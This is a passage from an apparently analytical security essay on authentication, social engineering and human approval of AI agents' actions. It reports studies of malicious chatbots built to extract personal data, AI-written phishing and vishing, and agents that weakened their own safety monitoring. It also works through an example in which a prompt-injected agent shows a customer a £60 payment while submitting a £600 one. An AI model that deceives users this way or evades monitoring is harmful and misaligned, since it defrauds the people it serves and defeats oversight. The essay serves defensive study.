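Neither factor depends on how hard it is to compute the secret from transcripts. The second factor rises as a scheme becomes easier to use. If a scheme met Hopper and Blum's usability goal, most people would complete a relayed login more than 90% of the time.

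Hopper and Blum's definition of an active adversary covers someone who tricks the person into revealing information and uses it later, but not someone the person helps during the login itself. Protocol 2 does not protect against this second kind of adversary. Its checks are meant to catch forged challenges, but a relayed challenge comes from the real verifier, so it always passes.

A time limit would not help much either. In the stronger schemes, people take between several seconds and about a minute to work out a response, while a computer can forward a challenge in a fraction of a second. Some trusted devices do not respond to an unfamiliar website, but a person who believes the page is genuine will answer.

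An adversary who uses a relay needs the person's help again for every login. A single relayed login exposes the toy secret, but it would reveal far too little to recover the digits for 100 pictures in Blocki and colleagues' scheme. In that scheme, the person's next login would still be safe if they refused to help again, although the adversary could already have emptied the account during the first one.

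### Passwords in exchange for chocolate

Giving away the secret itself is worse, and people do it surprisingly readily. *Trick with treat* (Happ, Melzer and Steffgen, 2016) tested whether a small gift would make people more willing to tell a stranger their password. Seven student interviewers gave 1,208 people in three towns in Luxembourg a two-minute questionnaire about computer use that included a question asking for their current password. Everyone received chocolates, either at the start, just before the password question or, in the control group, only at the end.

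The interviewers then revealed the purpose of the study and asked whether the answers about the password had been true. The published results cover the 724 people who said they had answered truthfully. Of these, 280 (39%) had given their password, and another 47% had given a hint about it. The final column of this table counts the same disclosures as a share of everyone in each group:

| When people received the chocolates | Gave their password, among those who said they had been truthful | Share of the whole group |
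|---|---|---|
| At the end | 76 of 255 (29.8%) | 17.8% |
| At the start | 103 of 258 (39.9%) | 25.3% |
| Just before the question | 101 of 211 (47.9%) | 27.1% |

The final column is a cautious estimate because it counts everyone left out of the published results as not disclosing their password. On this estimate, the gift still increases disclosure, but its timing hardly matters. The published results left out more people from the third group than from the others, which makes that group's published rate look higher. The evidence that a gift increases disclosure is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works best immediately before the request.

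Overall, 38.8% of the men and 38.5% of the women gave their password. Men did so more often only when the chocolates came just before the question, at 52.8% compared with 42.7% of women. These figures do not support the article's suggestion that men are generally far more likely than women to fall for such a request.

Happ and colleagues had only people's word that the passwords were real. Some people may have given a password they considered unimportant, and habits may have changed since the 2012 survey. But even in the control group, many people told a stranger their password without having received anything. The interviewers were polite students who displayed the logo of a respected institution, which probably encouraged trust.

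Many participants also supplied facts that help an adversary predict passwords. *Social Engineering by Chocolate* (Melzer and Steffgen, 2016) reports that 88% gave their name, 83% their date of birth and 50% their telephone number. Someone who refused to disclose a password could therefore still have made it easier to guess.

Nobody appears to have repeated this survey with human-computable secrets. Three favourite words would be as easy to tell an interviewer as a password. A random map of 26 letters would take longer to recite, and the digits assigned to 100 pictures would be hard to explain without the pictures. The extra effort might give people time to reconsider, but it would not stop someone who had decided to cooperate.

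### Chatbots that collect personal facts

A chatbot can ask many people for personal facts at little cost. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people. Each participant talked to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. One set was ordinary and harmless. The others made the chatbot ask for personal information openly, ask after first giving useful help, or ask while offering sympathy and emotional support. Participants believed the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and learned its full purpose afterwards.

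All three malicious approaches collected significantly more personal information than the harmless chatbot. The open and the helpful approaches collected the most, but people often noticed that these chatbots were collecting it. They rated them as riskier and were more likely to say they had given false or incomplete answers. The sympathetic chatbots collected less, but participants trusted them about as much as the harmless one and reported giving false information about as rarely.

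Zhan and colleagues checked some of these reports against participants' registered details. In 57 of the 61 cases they could verify, the person had correctly reported whether their answers were false. Of the 40 participants whose false answers they confirmed, 33 had talked to an open or helpful chatbot and only four to a sympathetic one. An adversary who wants to guess a secret may find a short list of true facts more useful than a longer list that includes false ones.

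The researchers also offered people a form asking for personal details in return for a more personalised conversation. Only 24% disclosed anything on the form, compared with over 90% of those who talked to malicious chatbots. This comparison does not isolate the effect of conversation, because people could skip the form and still take part, whereas the chatbot's questions were part of the activity they had signed up for.

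Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed sensitive details such as health conditions less often. This information overlaps with what password-guessing models such as PassLLM use. The trial did not try to guess participants' passwords, so it does not show how many accounts the information collected by the chatbots would have opened.

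The trial may underestimate what a chatbot could collect today. It used three open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 70 billion parameters, and the largest obtained the most information. But the participants were paid volunteers talking to a chatbot on a university's website, and some may have been less guarded than they would be elsewhere.

### Phishing emails and telephone calls

Most phishing experiments measure whether people click a link. A click may lead to a page that asks for a secret or displays a relayed challenge, but many people who click will go no further than that page. Click rates are therefore better for comparing messages than for estimating how many people would give up a secret.

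In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), researchers sent 101 participants one of four types of email. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails an AI system wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails with human help. The gap between ordinary and tailored emails is large, but the similarity between AI and human experts is less certain. If the groups were equal, each rate comes from only about 25 people, so a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 73% could easily produce a result of 54%.

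A much larger field experiment, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about tailored messages. The researchers started with the email addresses of 7,700 people, searched for information about them and used language models to write to them. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, people clicked links in personalised messages nearly three times as often as in generic ones, and each personalised message cost about three US cents. Criminals had previously reserved most such messages for valuable targets, such as finance directors.

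Personal details can make a phishing email more convincing or more suspicious. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 working adults in the United States rated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own workplaces. The simplest emails mentioned only the workplace. Higher levels added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project. Each added level raised the average rating by 2.4 points on a scale of 100. It also raised the odds that someone said they would open the link by 28%, which roughly doubled the odds over all three steps. But participants became suspicious when a detail was vague or wrong, or when an email did not fit how their workplace normally communicated.

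Participants knew that every email was a simulated phishing message, and they only said what they would do. The experiment therefore measures which messages seem plausible, not how many people they would deceive. Results also depend on who receives the messages. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on emails that Reuters had generated with chatbots. Four of the nine emails got no clicks. The 11% is far below the 54% in the trial with 101 people, but the messages and participants were too different for a direct comparison.

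*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019) describes a field experiment in which researchers made simulated scam calls to 3,000 members of a university who did not know about the study. They tested ten versions of the call over one working week. Falsifying the caller's number on the recipient's display significantly increased the disclosure of Social Security numbers, which Americans are supposed to keep private.

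Voice phishing ("vishing") calls used to need human operators. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system that conducts the whole conversation by itself. The researchers gave participants a mixture of public and sensitive information to use during three calls, without telling them that the callers were automated. ViKing obtained sensitive information from 52% of participants. The rate was 77% among those given no warning about the risks of disclosure and 33% among those given the strongest warning.

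The warning more than halved the disclosure rate, but a third of the people who received it still disclosed something. The sensitive information belonged to the experiment, so participants had nothing to lose by revealing it, and they might disclose their own secrets less often.

People may not be able to protect themselves by recognising an artificial voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners were poor at judging whether the voices in short scam recordings were human or artificial. The sample is small, and a longer conversation might give more clues than these recordings, which contained only the opening of a call. Even a human voice does not make a caller trustworthy. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, describes a call in which a polite woman talked to a couple for most of an hour. Both gave her personal information,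 and the wife confirmed her Medicare number and address. According to CMS, the conversation had not felt rushed or suspicious.

None of these experiments measured how often people answer a relayed challenge. A relay might succeed more often than a request for a password, because the person never has to say the secret aloud and may believe they are just logging in. Or it might succeed less often, because several minutes of mental arithmetic give the person longer to notice something odd. No good evidence yet shows which effect is stronger.

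### What general persuasion experiments add

Language models can persuade people very effectively in conversations about politics or charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000.

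The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm raised agreement by 6.9 points, again well below the AI systems. After the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, the gap between them and the AI narrowed to 4.1 points.

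The advantage seems to come from how much information a model can deliver. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its speed and message length to those of the debaters, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. People were also bad at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

In the same study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI system increased the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence. This result is more relevant to security than a change of opinion, because the participants did something they could not take back. But they risked at most £1, and the money went to a well-known charity.

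*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot in one group covertly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

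Covert persuasion changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about one percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for covert persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The main obstacle to covert persuasion was a lack of opportunity. Only a third of the treated users had encountered the subject after five weeks, so the researchers changed the platform to encourage conversations about economics. Even then, 40% never encountered it. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be about 0.057 standard deviations for each of them, so the covert arguments were weak even when they occurred.

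Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, which gives it one advantage in the comparison. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

This fading hardly matters to an adversary who wants a secret, because a person who discloses a password and regrets it an hour later has still disclosed it. The shortage of opportunities may matter less too. A criminal can create an opportunity by sending a message, and an AI agent that carries messages between a person and a verifier is present whenever the person logs in. The small effect of covert argument is therefore only weak evidence that logins are safe from persuasion.

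The large effects are weak evidence of danger because participants discussed a policy or a charity and had little reason to resist a good argument. Most people have heard that they should never share a password, and it is unclear whether 37 claims would persuade them to break that rule. The persuasion experiments show that a model can outperform skilled people in a conversation that somebody has agreed to have, but they do not measure how often people would give up secrets. The disclosure experiments are more relevant to that question, although they tested less capable persuaders.

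### Secrets that people can use but not describe

One response is to give people a secret that they cannot put into words. In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* (2012), Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues proposed doing this through implicit learning, which is how people learn to ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they do it. They wanted to protect users against coercion, but the method should also protect users who receive a friendly request, since they cannot describe the secret even if they want to.

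The user learns the secret by playing a computer game. Circles fall down six columns, and the player presses the matching key as each one reaches the bottom. The game adjusts its speed so that the player succeeds about 70% of the time. Most of the circles follow a hidden sequence of 30 keys that repeats throughout the training, which takes 30 to 45 minutes. There are about 248 billion possible sequences, so the secret has about 38 bits of entropy.

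To log in, the user plays for another five or six minutes. The game mixes the trained sequence with two unfamiliar ones and compares the proportions of correct key presses. If p₀ is the proportion for the trained sequence and p₁ and p₂ are the proportions for the others, the user passes when

p₀ > (p₁ + p₂)/2 + σ,

where σ is a margin that makes a lucky pass unlikely.

In the first experiment, 35 people pressed the right key 79.2% of the time during the trained sequence and 70.6% during the others. The difference was clear for the group but not for everyone in it:

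| Time since training | People with a reliable advantage on their own sequence |
|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 25 of 35 (71%) |
| One week | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Two weeks (test twice as long) | 49 of 80 (61%) |

The higher figure after two weeks probably reflects the longer test, not better memory. All three figures are well below the 90% acceptance rate that Hopper and Blum required of an identification protocol. Up to one person in 20 would meet the standard for a reliable advantage by chance, so a verifier that used it would be far easier to fool than one would expect from a 38-bit secret. Longer training and testing might reduce both false rejections and false acceptances, but the login is already slow.

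The secret seemed difficult to describe. When participants saw the trained sequence among unfamiliar ones, they rated it only slightly more familiar, at 6.5 out of 10 compared with 5.15. Bojinov and colleagues also tried to recover the sequence by testing people on every possible group of three keys. Participants pressed the right key 73.9% of the time for groups from their own sequence and 73.2% for the rest, a difference too small to reveal anything. With longer groups, participants performed detectably better on their own sequence, but there are many more groups to test.

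An adversary could also make captured users play complete sequences. Bojinov and colleagues calculate that an adversary who ran 100,000 tests on each of 100 captives, which would take about a year per person, would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of finding a valid sequence. This assumes that the adversary has not seen a login. Each login displays the trained sequence with the same two decoys, so someone who recorded one would have only three candidates to try on a captive.

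The user can still be persuaded to play. *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography* acknowledges that an adversary could force a trained user to log in to a remote system and then take over the session. The designers therefore require the user to come to a guarded entrance, where somebody can check that a real person is playing without electronic help. This requirement removes the main advantage of a memorised secret for Hopper and Blum's traveller, who wants to log in from far away.

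Implicit learning may be more useful as a memory aid. *Reinforcing System-Assigned Passphrases Through Implicit* describes a study with 780 people that used it to teach passphrases chosen by a computer. After a week, 88% of logins succeeded, and a login took about 14 seconds on average. A random passphrase is hard to predict, but its owner knows the words and can still be persuaded to reveal them.

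### Duress passwords and family code words

A duress password lets a person appear to cooperate with someone who is threatening them. The verifier accepts it like the normal password but quietly raises an alarm or limits what the session can do. The duress password works only if the adversary cannot tell which password the person has entered, and someone who recorded an earlier login could notice the difference. The alarm also requires a verifier that can still reach somebody who can help, so it is useless against an adversary who tests passwords on a stolen copy of the data.

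The bigger limitation is that a person must know they are under attack to use a duress password. The Luxembourg interviewees and the couple who spoke to the Medicare caller thought they were dealing with someone honest, so they would have had no reason to use one. Duress passwords are a defence against force, so they would not address most of the experiments above, which involved trust.

A family code word is meant for calls in which the person answering may not realise that anything is wrong. Software can copy a relative's voice, and a caller can falsify the number on the display. Relatives are therefore often advised to agree in advance on a word, which an impostor can't learn just by copying a voice, and to ask for it when someone calls with an urgent request for money or information.

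A caller who persuades one relative to say the family's password can then repeat it to another. Families may also choose words as predictable as Google users' answers to security questions. A random word is harder to guess, but people may forget it if they never use it, as many of Bonneau and Schechter's workers forgot their codes.

There is little evidence about how well code words work in practice. *It Really Worked!* describes an experiment in which 14 people, in seven pairs of relatives or friends, experienced scam calls with a cloned familiar voice and a trusted number. It examined how people experienced and responded to the calls, and was too small to estimate how often such calls succeed. No public trial appears to have compared families with and without a code word. Such a trial would need to measure whether people remember to ask for the word when a caller with a familiar voice asks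 for immediate help.

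## How people answer approval requests in deployed systems

A family code word helps only if somebody remembers to ask for it. Many computer systems instead show a request automatically, which the person must approve before a login or other action goes ahead. This protects people only if they notice the requests they ought to refuse.

### Repeated login prompts on phones

Many companies protect their employees' accounts with a password and a phone. After someone enters the right password, the employee's phone displays a request to approve the login. The employee can approve it with one tap, without calculating anything.

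An adversary who has stolen the password can trigger the same request repeatedly. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how people then accept a request by accident or just to make the notifications stop. This is usually called MFA fatigue, after multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password. Tech.co lists Cisco, Uber and Microsoft among the victims, and Cuenca's *MFA Fatigue Attacks* dates the Uber breach to 2022.

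Any single request is unlikely to succeed. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reported that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept a simple approval request on the first try. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* reported that 5% of 15,000 attacks between June 2023 and May 2024 succeeded. Most people who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 or more.

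"Fatigue" may therefore be a misleading name. If each request had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 4.9% of the time without anybody growing tired. Some people probably tap the wrong button or mistake the request for one of their own logins. The close match with Cisco's 5% could be a coincidence, since the two companies may have counted differently, but occasional lapses are enough to explain a figure of that size.

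Fraudulent approval requests cause a lot of damage even when the acceptance rate is low. In the first quarter of 2024, a user accepting a fraudulent request was the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents that Cisco Talos' response team handled.

Number matching is the standard remedy. The login screen displays a two-digit number, and the person has to type it into the app on their phone. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so a careless tap no longer lets the adversary in. Number matching protects much less well against persuasion, because the adversary can still give the person the number and persuade them to type it.

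Weinert wrote that in studies of live customers, number matching "eliminated" fatigue attacks when combined with extra details about the login, such as the app and the location. He did not give the number of customers or attacks. Because Microsoft tested both changes together, the result does not show how much number matching achieves alone. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for all notifications from its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

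### Three weeks of security warnings

Even without an adversary, people respond less to a request the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured this by asking people to install and rate three Android apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers added an invented, alarming permission to about a third of the warnings and recorded whether the participant then cancelled the installation.

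The analysis covers 102 people, who saw about five warnings a day. At the start, they cancelled 87% of the risky installations. By the end, people whose warnings always looked the same cancelled 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance cancelled 76%.

In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning lowered the odds of cancelling by about 2.7%. The effect of one warning is small, but an average participant saw about 71, enough to reduce the odds to roughly a seventh of their original value. A break of at least a day about doubled the odds, so people recovered some of their caution.

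The participants still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6.0 out of 7 and about the safe ones at 2.0. People can evidently approve a request they know is risky when it appears in a familiar dialog box.

Installing a risky app harmed no one in either group, so participants may also have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that only the group with unchanging warnings became so much less careful. They also ran a five-day laboratory experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, in which attention to repeated warnings fell and then partly recovered between days. Habituation and false alarms could both affect how people answer requests in a system where nearly every request is harmless.

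### How often Claude Code users say yes

An AI agent can produce far more requests than an app store. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands and edits files on the user's computer, and in manual mode it stops to ask for permission. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%, also from Anthropic. The rise could mean that users have become less careful or that the agent's requests have become more sensible.

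Many users stop answering individual requests. Resilient Cyber reports, from Anthropic's data, that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. In the August 2026 article, Anthropic added that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Sixty-two per cent of users had either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer).

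Growing trust is one explanation for the increase with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, suggests that because manual approval is the default, some people may instead be getting round to changing a setting they never liked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been keener on automation from the start than those who gave up earlier.

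Anthropic published its August figures to explain why it was taking most of these decisions away from users. In auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The company argued that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click through requests by reflex, and pointed out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The contrast suggests that people look at plans more closely, but it is weak evidence about safety, because a user may reject a plan just because they want the program built differently.

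### Approval rates and refusals of harmful requests

A high approval rate is what one would expect if most requests are harmless. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, a the chance that a person approves a harmless request, and r the chance that they refuse a harmful one. The overall approval rate is then

(1 − h)a + h(1 − r).

Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and two people approve harmless requests at the same rate. If one of them refuses every harmful request and the other refuses none, their approval rates differ by only one percentage point. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating r, which is what matters for safety.

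Researchers can measure r by planting requests they know are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed.

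Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher refusal rate among people outside the software industry. (This is not the Yan who attacked Undercover and other picture schemes.) Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who received a separate approval request for each action allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and refused about 60% of the unrequested ones.

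Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and people approve 94.1% of the harmless ones. The share of harmful requests is invented for the example, but the refusal rates come from the two experiments:

| People refuse harmful requests as often as | Harmless requests approved (of 9,900) | Harmful requests approved (of 100) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants | 9,316 | 40 | 93.6% |
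| Anthropic's testers | 9,316 | 86 | 94.0% |

More than twice as many harmful actions go ahead in the second case, yet the approval rates differ by less than half a percentage point. Both rates are close to the 93% that Anthropic once reported for Claude Code. That 93% could therefore come from users who catch most harmful requests or from users who miss nearly all of them.

### Why the two experiments differ

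Yan's participants had little to do except judge the agent's actions, which were described on screen in plain language. More than a third of those actions were unrequested, so people had good reason to keep checking. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish coding work, and each saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Real use of a coding agent is probably closer to Anthropic's test.

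But the testers were also working in an environment that did not contain their own files, and they might have been more careful if their files had been at risk. Anthropic was promoting its own product, and in reporting this experiment it did not state how many harmless commands auto mode blocked. That number matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command.

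About 17% of the testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approved them fastest.

Yan's figure of 60% has a different weakness, because an unrequested action can still be welcome. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people might have wanted. Excluding that action, participants refused 68% of the unrequested ones. Even so, about a third let the agent read private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

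Reducing the number of requests did not make people more careful in this experiment. A second group of 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received about 11 requests instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they had to decide on, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action separately. The comparison is imperfect because people saw only the requests their own rules required, and Yan assigned some late recruits to this group without randomising. It still suggests that habituation is not the only reason people approve actions they did not ask for.

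Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The user had not explicitly requested a seriously harmful action that occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is some evidence that manual approval misses real dangers. But users chose the mode, and someone working on an important database may prefer to approve each step, so the manual sessions may have been riskier to begin with.

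### What developers report about their own approvals

Independent surveys suggest that many approvals receive little thought. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often people approve seven types of action without close review. For at least one type, 64% answered "often" or "very often". For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services, so people seem to take some account of the risk.

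Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance. An agent can delete a file or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so even a careful review of that code may miss the problem or catch it too late.

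Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both what they had heard and how many requests they approved. Similarly, people in the app experiment kept installing apps with permissions that they considered dangerous.

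These figures are self-reported, and the sample is not representative of developers in general. Some respondents may have been embarrassed to admit carelessness, which would make the true figures higher. But approving a request without close review may be reasonable if the agent is working on a disposable copy.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How carefully people answered approval requests depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how much time they had and what the action might do. The same person can therefore give different answers to the same request on different days. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A system that learned from them to stop asking could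 permanently allow actions that the user approved only because they were tired.

### What usage logs can and cannot show

An approval log records which button someone pressed and when. With enough logs, a company can count approvals, see when people switch to automatic approval and measure how long each request stayed on the screen. Someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it, but someone who takes two minutes may have studied it or been away from the screen.

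Approval counts also leave out other kinds of supervision. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones (about 9% versus 5%), according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Someone who approves everything in advance may therefore still be watching the work and stepping in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they did this. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Interruptions therefore suggest that people monitor the agent's work, but not necessarily its safety.

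Users sometimes can't tell what they are approving, even if they read the whole request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A command that starts a script can look routine however much damage the script does. Because the collection consists of reported problems, it can't show how often approvals go wrong.

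*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar lapse when an agent returns finished work. People stay involved and accept the result, but do not properly evaluate its substance. Their acceptance would look the same in a log as that of someone who had checked everything.

Logs also cannot show how broadly a user meant an instruction to apply. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, describes two October 2026 cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their safety monitoring. The dispute was therefore over what the users had authorised, not who had given the instructions.

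## What a human approval of an AI agent's action can prove

When a user and a company disagree about what the user authorised, they may have to rely on a recorded approval. Such a record could be evidence for four claims:

- Identity: the right person answered.
- Match: the answer belongs to this request and no other.
- Display: the person saw the request as the machine will carry it out.
- Consent: the person understood the request and freely agreed to it.

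Human-computable schemes are meant to prove identity, which is most of what a login needs. But a customer can prove their identity and still approve a payment they have never seen.

### A payment that the agent describes and delivers

Suppose the bank customer asks an AI agent to buy a bicycle helmet for £60. While searching, the agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from the customer, which is called prompt injection. It asks the bank to pay £600 to a stranger. The bank sends a challenge to get the customer's approval, but the agent carries every message between them and controls what the customer sees.

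| | At the bank | On the customer's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | £600 to a stranger | £60 to the helmet shop |
| Challenge | 4 7 1 0 8 3 9 2 6 5 | 4 7 1 0 8 3 9 2 6 5 |
| Correct response | 1 | 1 |

The customer types 1 as usual. After six correct responses, the bank pays the stranger.

The responses are good evidence of identity. If the customer completes six rounds correctly 90% of the time and a guesser does so once in a million attempts, a correct set is 900,000 times as likely from the customer as from the guesser. But this assumes that the agent cannot work out the responses. With the toy scheme, the agent learns the whole secret from a single approval and can answer the next request alone. With Blocki and colleagues' 100-picture scheme, the agent would need about 167 six-round approvals, if their conjecture holds at that size. That would take more than five months at one login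 a day, but only 17 days at ten payments a day.

The responses are weaker evidence of a match. The bank can record which challenge it issued for which payment and accept each challenge only once, so nobody can use the responses for a different payment. But the customer does not see that record and cannot tell from the ten digits whether the payment is for £60 or £600.

The responses don't support the display claim, because they depend only on the secret and the challenge, not on which payment the screen shows. A completed approval can even be a warning sign. Suppose this customer would approve the helmet 95% of the time and a £600 payment to a stranger 5% of the time. If the screen shows the helmet when the real payment is the £600 one, the customer who approves is consenting only to the helmet. Yet the bank is 19 times as likely to receive a correct approval for the £600 payment in that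 case as it would be if the screen showed the real payment.

How much the responses prove also depends on who needs convincing. In Hopper and Blum's setting, the bank knows the customer's secret, so it could have written the whole transcript itself. If the customer denies having answered, the transcript alone cannot prove to a court that they did. It therefore does not provide non-repudiation, the security term for evidence that prevents someone from credibly denying what they did.

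### Passkeys and transaction signing

A digital signature is better evidence for a third party. A trusted device signs with a private key, and the bank checks the signature with the matching public key. The bank can't use the public key to produce signatures, so it can't forge the customer's approval.

The three kinds of answer depend on different things:

Mental response = f(secret, challenge)
Passkey = sign(key for this website, challenge)
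Transaction signature = sign(key, challenge, payee, amount)

Passkeys use a standard called WebAuthn. When the customer registers, the device creates a key for the bank's website. At each login, the bank sends a random challenge, the browser gives the device the website's name, and the device signs the challenge with the key for that website. A fake website has a different name, so the device has no suitable key, and a relay fails even if the customer believes the page is genuine.

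NIST calls this verifier name binding and considers another method, channel binding, more secure. With channel binding, the device signs an identifier for the encrypted connection. A relay needs two connections, one to the customer and one to the bank, so the signature from the first won't be valid on the second. This protects the customer even if an adversary has fraudulently obtained a certificate for the bank's website.

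Neither kind of binding stops an agent that uses the bank's real website. The agent can enter the £600 payment there and tell the customer that the passkey request is for the helmet. The device signs because the request does come from the bank. The bank could derive the challenge from the payment details, which would give strong evidence that the signature matches the payment. But the customer would still not see those details unless the device displayed them.

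Some separate devices receive the payee and the amount, show them on their own screen and sign exactly those details when the customer presses a button. In the example, the customer would see £600 and an unfamiliar name. If the agent sent the device the £60 helmet payment instead, the signature would cover only that payment, and the bank would reject it for the £600 one.

This evidence is only as reliable as the device and the details it displays. Someone may have tampered with the device, or its screen may be too small to show the whole transaction. The customer also learns little from an accurate account number if they don't know whose account it is.

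### Five methods against three adversaries

| Method | Observing adversary | Predicting adversary | Persuading adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised password | Needs one login | Often succeeds if the person chose the password, seldom if it is long and random | Can obtain the password or use a relay |
| Mental challenge-response | Needs anything from one login to a great many, depending on the scheme | Gains little if the secret is random | Can obtain the secret or use a relay |
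| Number matching on a phone | Can't reuse an old approval | May guess the password that comes before it, but not the phone's key | Can give the person the number to type |
| Passkey | Can't reuse a signature or learn the key from it | Can't guess the key, but may guess the device's PIN after stealing the device | Can't use a false website, but can persuade the person to approve an action on the real one |
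| Separate device that displays and signs | Can't reuse a signature or learn the key from it | Can't guess the key, but may guess the device's PIN after stealing the device | Can't hide the payment details, but can persuade the person that they are correct |

The methods differ in another way when the adversary is the agent itself. The next table assumes that the agent controls the customer's computer but not their phone or signing device:

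| Method | Identity | Match | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised password | None after the first use, since the agent has seen the password | None | None |
| Mental challenge-response | Good until the agent has seen too many responses | Only in the bank's records | None |
| Number matching on a phone | Good if the customer has the phone | Links the phone to one login or request | Only if the phone shows the payment |
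| Passkey | Strong if the customer has the device | Strong if the bank derives the challenge from the payment | Usually only the website's name |
| Separate device that displays and signs | Strong if the customer has the device | Strong | Strong if the device is sound |

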